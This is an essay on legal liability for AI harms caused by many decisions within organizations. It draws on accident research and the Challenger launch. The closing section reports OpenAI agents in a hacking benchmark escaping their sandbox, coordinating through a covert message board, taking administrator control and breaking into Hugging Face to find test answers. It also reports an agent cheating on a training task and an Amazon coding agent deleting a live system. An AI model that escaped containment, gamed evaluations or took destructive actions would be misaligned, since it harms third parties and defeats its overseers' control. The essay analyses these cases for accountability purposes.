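# Legal responsibility for AI harms with many causes inside an organization

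## Who can the law make pay when an AI system causes harm?

Someone injured by an AI system will usually seek compensation through tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, and if she wins, the court orders the defendant to pay. Regulators and prosecutors can also act, but the United States still has little regulation of AI development, so much of the legal response comes from lawsuits filed after the harm. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. A defendant is liable for negligence only if it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.

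A negligence suit is simplest when one person did one careless thing. But many people work on an AI system before it reaches the public, and a harm may result from a dozen small decisions, none of which would have caused it alone. The law could then make any of three parties pay: the individuals at fault, the organization as a whole, or whoever ran the activity, whether or not they were at fault.

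### One wrong answer, many hands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers collect and filter data, train a base model on it, refine that model ("fine-tuning"), combine it with other software, release it, and monitor and update it. Different companies sometimes handle different stages.

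Take an invented case. A pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant, which runs on a model from a separate AI developer. A woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant tells her yes. The two drugs together raise the risk of internal bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. Behind the answer lie these decisions:

- Data: an engineer at the developer writes a filter that throws out badly formatted web pages. Many tables of drug interactions go with them.
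- Training: the new model does slightly worse than the old one on medical questions. The team puts this down to noise, since the overall score went up.
- Fine-tuning: the developer's raters compare pairs of answers and tend to prefer the short, confident one. The model learns to leave out warnings.
- Testing: the plan allowed two weeks for medical questions. A manager cuts that to four days to keep the release date, and the testers spend them on overdoses and never get to everyday painkillers.
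- Release: the documentation does mention weak results on drug interactions, in one line of a long document.
- Integration: the pharmacy's software team tells the assistant to answer in two sentences. It also switches off an optional medical filter, which had been blocking too many harmless questions.
- Monitoring: two customers complain about similar answers, and a support worker at the pharmacy marks both complaints as low priority.

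Hardly anyone on this list did anything a colleague would have called reckless. The missing tables are a latent condition, accident researchers' term for a weakness that earlier decisions built into the organization and that causes no harm until other failures combine with it.

Responsibility here is spread among people and also among companies. The engineer, the raters and the manager all work for the developer. If the patient can sue the developer as a single defendant, it matters little to her how blame is divided among its staff, and the developer's management could at least have seen all of their decisions together. But the pharmacy is a separate company, with its own lawyers and its own reasons to blame the developer. Only a contract and a long document connected the two firms' parts in the failure, and nobody at either firm knew both that the tables were missing and that the filter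 was off.

### What the patient must prove

To win in negligence, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. When the harm has many causes inside an organization, each of these can be harder to prove, some more than others.

A duty of care is easiest to establish when the harm is physical. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A pharmacy can foresee a question about painkillers, but harm to a patient is less foreseeable to the developer of a model that also writes poems and computer code. English lawyers have drawn roughly the same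 distinction. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues opinions on how English law treats new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for harm it carelessly causes, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not, where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The duty is also narrower when nobody is physically hurt. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Under existing American doctrine, the developer owed that customer no duty, because negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

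Breach is harder to prove, because a reasonable professional might have done the same as many of the people on the list. Any carelessness lies in the combination of their decisions, which nobody chose. A claim against the company avoids some of this difficulty. Ramakrishnan points out that courts in car design cases look at the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate release decisions and the fatality rate of the whole product line, and that they can do the same for AI without reconstructing what went on inside the model. He also proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when it has plainly malfunctioned. This is not current law, and it is debatable whether a wrong answer about ibuprofen is a plain enough malfunction to qualify.

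The many-hands problem is most difficult when proving causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Some of the decisions clearly meet it. If the medical filter had been on, the patient would not have seen such an answer. The missing warning is harder to attribute, because fine-tuning had taught the model to drop warnings and the pharmacy's two-sentence limit would have left no room for one anyway. Reversing either decision alone would still have left her without a warning, so neither is a but-for cause of its absence. The shortened testing raises a different difficulty, because nobody can say whether ten more days would have turned up this question, or whether the developer would have delayed the release if it had been found. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, bases part of his case on this difficulty of proving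 that skipped tests led to harm.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the rules for this problem before. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may find that the act caused it. On that reasoning, the patient has a decent argument about the testing. English courts have a doctrine of "material contribution" for harm that several wrongdoers produced when no single one was a but-for cause. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, report the taskforce's illustration, in which two waste plants, one of them run by an AI system, carelessly release equal amounts of pollution into a river and together exceed a threshold. As they describe it, the example does not quite show the gap, because if neither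 plant alone would have crossed the threshold, each one is a but-for cause. If there were three plants and any two were enough to cross the threshold, the test would fail for all three.

This patient can easily show damage, since a hospital stay is a clear injury. Other claimants would fail on this requirement. If the assistant gave a hundred thousand people slightly worse advice and each lost a day of good health, hardly any would sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that when a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and that damage to an election does not amount to an injury or loss of property for any individual.

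Researchers disagree about whether all this makes existing law unsuitable. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open. They note that victims can already sue, but that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. AI agents working with little human oversight add to the uncertainty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes liability law as increasingly ill-equipped for AI because it relies on traceable causal chains and identifiable human agents. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, disagrees with this view of the problem. She argues that people still control the risks, though control has dispersed among many of them, and that tort law should be used to find out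 who has it.

When an AI system causes a single bodily injury, those who are optimistic that the law can make the developer pay seem to have the stronger argument. The patient's lawyers can demand the developer's internal records, and Ramakrishnan expects that claimants with egregious facts will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But he thinks the expense and uncertainty of getting that far lead claimants to settle for less and keep some from suing at all. A company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent the rest.

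### Who pays, and what must be proved

The three candidate answers to "who should pay?" mix two separate choices. Lawmakers can make either an individual or an organization pay. They can also require proof of fault or, under strict liability, only proof that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Together, these choices give four possible arrangements. The strict-liability examples come from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, with a company added to his dynamite example.

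| | Claimant must prove fault and causation | Claimant must prove only causation |
|---|---|---|
| **An individual pays** | A motorist runs a red light and pays the cyclist she hits. | A man's pet tiger bites off his neighbour's hand. He pays, however good the cage. |
| **An organization pays** | A delivery firm pays because its driver, on his round, carelessly hit a cyclist. | A demolition company pays when rubble from its blasting hits a passer-by, however carefully it worked. |

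The delivery firm's case is an example of vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The firm pays even if its managers did everything right, but this differs from strict liability because the cyclist still has to prove that the driver was careless. In the pharmacy case, that means finding a careless employee somewhere in the chain. Lior, in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, would treat the AI system itself as the subordinate, in the driver's place, and make whoever has most control over it pay. Whittaker reports that the English statement rejects this idea because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable.

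Product liability, a maker's or seller's liability for harm from a defective product, belongs partly in each of the two columns. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the American version as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. Product liability may not apply to the chat assistant at all, because American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and in England strict product liability currently covers AI only when it comes inside a physical object such as a robot.

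"Enterprise liability" has several meanings. Some scholars use it for the general theory that a business should bear the accident costs its activity typically creates, and they may mean vicarious liability, strict liability or both. American lawyers have also used it for holding a whole industry collectively liable when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. In company law, it can mean treating a parent and its subsidiaries as one firm, so that a claimant can recover from the parent's assets. From here on, it means that the organization pays for harm arising from its activity, whichever member contributed. This definition covers the whole bottom row of the table and does not specify what the claimant must prove.

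### What the payment is for

Making someone pay can compensate the victim, punish the wrongdoer or deter future harm, and these aims do not always call for the same defendant to pay. Compensation covers an injured patient's hospital bill and lost wages. Any solvent payer can provide it, and an insurance fund might do so more cheaply than a lawsuit. Punishment depends on blame, so American juries can add punitive damages when a defendant showed reckless indifference to other people's rights, but it would be odd to punish a company whose staff made only ordinary mistakes. Deterrence works because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Compensation can conflict with deterrence. A generous insurance policy ensures that the patient is paid, but it may also leave the developer less concerned about preventing further injuries, unless the insurer charges careless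 clients more.

Many tort lawyers would put justice between the two parties ahead of all of these. Ramakrishnan also places it at the core of tort doctrine, but he mostly sets it aside for frontier AI, partly because the risks may include biological catastrophe, where preventing harm plausibly matters more than doing justice between two litigants. The comparison that follows takes the same view and judges each arrangement mainly by deterrence, meaning whether it leads companies to make sensible safety investments. Safety investment here means the money, time and speed a company gives up to make harm less likely or less severe.

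The market alone probably produces too little testing. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Suppose the ten days of testing that the manager cut would have cost $300,000 and prevented, on average, $2 million worth of injuries. Cutting them left everyone worse off, except perhaps the developer. But more testing is not always better. If a further six months would have cost $10 million and prevented another $200,000 worth of injuries, society would do better to spend that money elsewhere. Customers would also wait half a year for a service that mostly gives them correct answers.

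Those answers matter because many of an AI model's benefits go to people other than its developer, so the developer has no commercial reason to weigh them in full. Liability, however, makes it weigh the harms. Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might stop the model from teaching programming to anyone. Economists have modelled how much strict liability and negligence each create this risk. The pharmacy could face it too. If its assistant refused every question about medicines, it would never again recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, but it also couldn't warn a customer who was about to take a double dose by mistake.

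## Why do accidents in complex organizations rarely have one culprit?

Making someone pay for accidents can prevent them only if the payer could have done something about them. So it matters which decisions cause accidents, whether a court could identify those decisions afterwards, and who could have changed them. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have worked on these questions for decades, mostly by studying nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft. They disagree about a lot, but hardly any think the person who made the last mistake before an accident is usually the one who could most easily have prevented it.

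### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave the name "problem of many hands" to the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government decision when so many officials contribute to it in so many ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he defended personal responsibility instead. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) writes that a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission was a cause of it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

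Much of Thompson's argument concerns excuses. He doesn't excuse an official because someone else would have done the same thing if she hadn't. That is often true in a large organization, where staff are replaceable, but it would excuse each replacement too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, leaving aside any other act that was enough by itself to cause the harm, the harm would not have happened without it. By that standard, the fine-tuning and the two-sentence limit in the pharmacy case both count as causes of the missing warning. He is equally strict about ignorance. An executive is responsible for a shortcut her staff took if she should have known that people with strong incentives to finish quickly tend to take shortcuts, even if she didn't foresee that particular one.

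Thompson concedes that this goes only so far. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, an investigator can give everyone their fair share of blame and still find that the damage exceeds the sum of the shares. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers are too quick to claim such shortfalls, mainly because of their methods. Tort lawyers can leave that dispute partly unresolved because damages have never tracked blame very closely. A driver who glances away for a second may owe millions. The mismatch is more troubling when the law aims to punish.

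Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she found the problem. Companies produce software without making anyone responsible for every decision. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished system depends on other systems. It also depends on hardware, so after a failure nobody may know whether the code or the machine is at fault. Machine learning adds another layer, because a developer may build on a pre-trained model that many other people helped make. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through such components as a technical problem that engineers can solve.

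Nissenbaum also worried about the word "bug", which lets programmers present errors as a natural hazard. Which errors count as unavoidable changes over time, because better debugging tools can make it careless to miss an error that was once excusable. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning can instead make errors easier to excuse, because some error is built into the statistics. They imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developer can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected failures. A court hearing a negligence claim would have to decide whether the missed cancer belonged to the 6% of failures that nobody could reasonably have removed.

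### Faults that lie in wait

The psychologist James Reason (1997) distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a nurse, and it causes harm almost immediately. Latent conditions come from designers and managers, and may go unnoticed for years. Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In the pharmacy case, the slices included the medical tests, the optional filter and the complaints desk, and the question about ibuprofen got through all of them.

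After an accident, managers tend to write another procedure or "blame and train" the person most directly involved. Reason thought these responses relieve the managers' anxiety but may leave the organization just as exposed, because the next employee works under the same latent conditions.

This seems to favour suing the company over its poor design and management, but finding a latent condition after an accident may prove very little. Dekker, another safety researcher, describes a view on which every system has hidden vulnerabilities, however well its engineers designed and built it. To win in negligence, a claimant must also show that a reasonable company would have found the particular vulnerability and spent the money to remove it.

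Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, was more pessimistic still. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he focused on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It has tight coupling if one step follows another so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A university has only the first property, since a problem in one department can wait, and a dam has only the second, since its workings are simple. A nuclear plant has both, and Perrow concluded that such plants will sometimes have serious accidents whatever their staff do. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

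Perrow argues that the most important decision is whether to build and run the system at all, and that training the operators better or suing one of them would change little. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, whose failures may come from their interactions with one another and with the software around them. An evaluator who tests each model by itself could miss the danger.

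### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the physical cause to one joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each joint between the booster's steel sections had two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas. Engineers expected the second ring to seal the joint if the first failed.

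The engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had calculated that the pressure of ignition would squeeze the joints shut. A test in 1977 showed that it pulled them open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that making no change to the design was "unacceptable". He also drafted a memo for his branch chief in 1979 that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", and the Commission found no sign that anyone replied. NASA and Thiokol fitted larger rings and thicker shims and carried on. The risk they accepted then grew in steps:

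- November 1981: on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a first ring. The designers had expected the gas not to touch the rings at all.
- December 1982: after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Three months later NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup.
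- February 1984: a flight came back with two damaged rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held in the laboratory. On the strength of that margin, Marshall recorded that the damage was no obstacle to future launches.
- January 1985: on the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F, soot blew past the first ring and heat reached the second.
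- July 1985: another flight had shown damage to a second ring, in a different joint. Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", and its booster manager then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

One of NASA's safety checks probably made the damage worse, through the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. To test the rings for leaks, technicians blew air into the joint. When they began using higher pressure, the air punched small holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and each hole could direct a jet of hot gas onto the rubber. According to the Commission's table, gas or heat had reached the rings between booster sections on one of the first nine flights. After the pressure increase, this happened on six of the next fifteen.

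On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures in the twenties. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the joints well, explained that cold rubber would seal too slowly. He later told the Commission that it was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the call, someone asked him to put numbers on his concern, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

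Thiokol's managers left the line to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later testified that his team normally had to prove a rocket was ready, but that evening they had somehow ended up trying to prove it would fail. A Marshall manager decided not to mention the dispute to the senior officials who would approve the launch. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the call.

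### Why Vaughan found no rule-breaker

The three most controversial violations alleged against NASA's managers had in fact followed the agency's rules, according to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). The sociologist Diane Vaughan discovered this thirteen months into a study of organizations that break rules, when she compared the alleged violations with NASA's written procedures. She had chosen NASA as a case because she thought, like most readers of the Commission's report, that its managers had committed misconduct by knowingly gambling with the danger.

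Vaughan argues that the Commission misread NASA's vocabulary. Its members took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared flying with "acceptable" damage to Russian roulette. But Vaughan found the phrase "acceptable risk" on the charts for other shuttle parts, because a NASA procedure required engineers to say which remaining risks they accepted. When Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" in 1985, he was using an official category that also covered more than 700 other parts.

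Diane Vaughan called what happened in the space shuttle program before the Challenger accident the normalization of deviance. After a flight, engineers found damage that the design did not allow for and treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate that much. When the next flight returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging later damage. No single step was large. Engineers and managers took these steps together, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the earlier risk assessments.

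Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped. Tight budgets and a crowded schedule had made compromise part of ordinary engineering. One manager told her he spent more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea. The organization's structure also hid how serious the problem was. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued for a day over thick packs of charts, but by the top level the presentation had shrunk to two pages and took ten minutes.

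Her evidence that the managers followed the rules is convincing, but the evidence that engineers and managers saw the risk alike is weaker. Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. (The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two.) People may sign the same chart while believing quite different things about it. Ray's 1979 memo also reads like a real protest, even if he later helped put some of the fixes in place.

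Following the rules isn't a complete defence in tort law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs didn't carry them. The court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could accept everything Vaughan says about NASA's culture and still find NASA careless.

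### Drift and lost control

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in 1997 how an organization can drift into danger during normal work. He pictured its activity as moving within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload for staff, and an accident. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. In the pharmacy case, neither the manager who shortened the tests nor the team that switched off the filter could see how much of the safety margin the other had used up.

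If Rasmussen is right, liability can help prevent accidents by making it more expensive to approach the boundary, but only if the cost falls on whoever sets the budget and the deadlines. An engineer who fears a lawsuit may work more carefully within the four days she has for testing, but she can't restore the original two weeks.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sees accidents as failures of control. Legislators, regulators, managers and operators each impose safety constraints on the level below, and need feedback on whether those constraints are working. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or when the people in charge have false beliefs about what they are controlling. Before the Challenger accident, for example, several NASA managers still believed that the second O-ring would nearly always work, years after NASA had officially stopped counting on it.

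A missing constraint contributed to an AI accident at Amazon in December 2025. A coding agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a fault in a billing service, deleted the live system in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. But as Medsker and Virmani point out, Amazon's rule that two people must approve such a change covered only human engineers. The engineer could have asked for narrower permissions, though only management could have extended the rule to agents. The same distinction will matter for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

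### What a court could find out

Each theory implies a different place to look for the cause, and courts can examine some of those places more easily than others.

| Theory | Decisions that cause accidents | Who could change them | What a court could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands (Thompson, Nissenbaum) | Many small contributions | Individuals, within their own jobs; above them, whoever assigns the jobs | Who did what, if the company kept records |
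| Latent conditions (Reason) | Choices about design, staffing and budgets, often years earlier | Designers and managers | The weakness itself, but not easily whether anyone should have spotted it |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | The choice to run a complex, tightly coupled system | Owners and legislators | That the company ran the system and that harm followed |
| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | A series of small extensions of the accepted risk | Someone who compares today's standard with the original one | Signed approvals that look like good practice |
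| Drift (Rasmussen) | Everyday savings of money and effort | Whoever sets budgets and deadlines | Budgets and schedules, but seldom a decision to be unsafe |
| Failed control (Leveson) | Missing rules, checks or feedback | Managers and regulators | Gaps between the written controls and actual practice |

The table mostly supports making the organization pay, since the people who could have changed the decisions are usually those who run it. It is less clear whether the claimant should also have to prove fault. A court can easily identify a missing approval rule, but it would struggle with a standard that slipped a little every year, because each slip would have paperwork showing that someone competent approved it.

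Hindsight makes judging fault harder still. Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this affects legal judgments. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and most thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants read much the same evidence after learning that the flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for deciding against the precautions.

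Vaughan believes that hindsight distorted the Challenger inquiry in a similar way. Fifteen working engineers joined the call on the eve of the launch, but the Commission heard testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. This made the choice look simpler than it had been.

The flight data contained a warning about the cold. The discussion that night focused largely on two flights on which soot had escaped, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and from those two, temperature hardly seemed to matter. The Commission later plotted the flights without damage as well. Counting only the joints between booster sections, gas or heat had reached the rings on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the nineteen warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The 63°F dividing line is chosen with hindsight. Before the launch, though, NASA and Thiokol had all of these figures, and Thiokol's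 engineers objected to the cold.

Jurors in a negligence case are therefore likely to overrate how obvious a danger was, even when they are right that somebody should have noticed it. A careful company may end up paying for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and its managers may then pay for precautions that aren't worth their cost. This bias would do less harm under strict liability, because the jury would not have to decide how the risk looked before the accident.

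### Do system explanations let managers off?

When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had argued against the launch until nobody would listen, yet in her account his choice and the managers' choices seemed to come from the same culture.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, makes a similar complaint about the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which declined to blame individuals and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that a reformer who reads this cannot tell which officials failed to share information, or whose job to redesign. Even someone who doesn't want to punish anyone needs to know who decided what, and what else they could realistically have done. He proposes that after a disaster, organizations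 appoint named overseers to find and correct structural weaknesses, so that everyone will know whom to blame if the same weakness causes another disaster. He admits that it is difficult for overseers to be independent when much of what they need to know comes from colleagues who trust them.

Vaughan's explanation of why Lund changed his mind is compatible with saying that he could have refused, so Thompson's complaint doesn't refute it. System explanations also don't always protect the powerful. Silbey, reviewing research on "safety culture", found that managers and consultants often reduce it to the attitudes of individual workers, frequently those with the least authority.

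The opposite objection to Perrow comes from a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. In the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex, tightly coupled operations with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, spare capacity and a willingness to let junior people stop the work. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing. Perrow's defenders reply that a good record may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long series of near misses.

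The debate between Perrow and the Berkeley group is unresolved. If the Berkeley group is right, spending on safety can make a company much safer, and liability can give it a reason to spend. If Perrow is right about a given technology, a company can lower the risk much further only by using the technology less. An AI developer racing a rival to release a model has little in common with a carrier crew that trains for months on the same routine, so it seems unwise to assume that developers will match the Navy's safety record.

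In 2008 the sociologist Maurizio Catino contrasted an individual-blame logic, in which accident investigators look for the person whose error caused the harm, with an organizational logic, in which they look for the conditions that made the error likely so that someone can remove them. *Between an accusatory paradigm, based on individual blame*, an article on the same contrast, warns that an organization that only punishes or removes the culprit risks having someone else repeat the error. NASA's later history fits this warning. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigators' findings resembled those on Challenger.

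Professional investigators look for more than culprits. Holloway and Johnson's *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* examined major inquiries by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and rejected the charge that the Board neglects organizational causes. American law bars claimants from using the Board's reports as evidence in damages suits, so a court has to reach its own view. Advocates of a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, worry that lawsuits make people less willing to talk.

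A court that makes the company pay does not have to choose a culprit. It can leave the managers to work out which procedures to change, since they usually know far more about that than a judge does. However, the managers may dismiss an engineer instead if that is cheaper than changing the procedures.

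## Who was responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using exercises from a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its newest models could hack. It ran the models as agents, AI systems that work through a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI meant the agents to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. They exploited a series of software flaws to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for answers to the test.

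No employee told the agents to break into Hugging Face. But employees had chosen the exercises and switched off the usual safeguards, and some had noticed an agent getting onto the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI added in an August 26 technical report that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nearly everything the public knows about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour, but METR has acknowledged that their report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated.

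### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had made some of the important choices before anyone saw a problem. It ran the hacking tests without the safeguards it puts on its public products, because it sensibly wanted to know what the models could do without them. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend. OpenAI already had software that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on most of its internal coding agents. That software was not running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. The choice of exercises was also a problem, because the 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents that looked for outside help were mostly stuck on those.

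Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board for agents, and also saw unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether it told anyone. The team could have alerted the security staff or asked for the training runs to stop. Stopping them might have mattered a good deal, because the model that later did most of the damage had access to the message board and the internet during its training.

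On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found the message board and saw that agents were using the software store to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. That advice looks bad now, but some activity that resembles hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability. Agents had also gained administrator control of the store the day before, but OpenAI says it found evidence of this only in July. The responders could still have advised stopping the run, or made sure that senior people heard about the message board.

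Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, removed the credentials the agents had shared, blocked the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or did not understand what it meant. But the team in late May and the responders of June 27 had both found it, so at least two groups of employees had information that the people handling the July incident needed. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. Whoever did could have waited, or insisted on running the reasoning monitor. Even without knowing about the message board, that person had good reason to ask what the agents had been doing with administrator control.

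The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI estimates that its reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the revised monitor OpenAI had in late August, so the version available in July might have done worse.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. The day after, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own models were probably responsible. An employee who knew about both the May and June findings might have suspected this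 on July 16. The delay did little further harm to Hugging Face, but on July 19 agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and the company did not shut down the last copy of the research model until July 29.

### Was it the models or the management?

Much of OpenAI's explanation concerns how the models behaved. It describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which agents faced exercises that may have been impossible, had learned in training to keep trying, and picked up new goals from one another's messages. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score.

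But OpenAI also admits to management failures. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have". The second wording would be more useful to a claimant, although OpenAI adds in both places that it is speaking with hindsight.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators should start by asking what managers decided and what they were responsible for. In their view, an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved is helping to build the company's defence. They describe 64 days of ordinary operational failures, from the observation in May to the final shutdown. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal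 processes. Princeton University's technology policy centre published their longer report on the incident.

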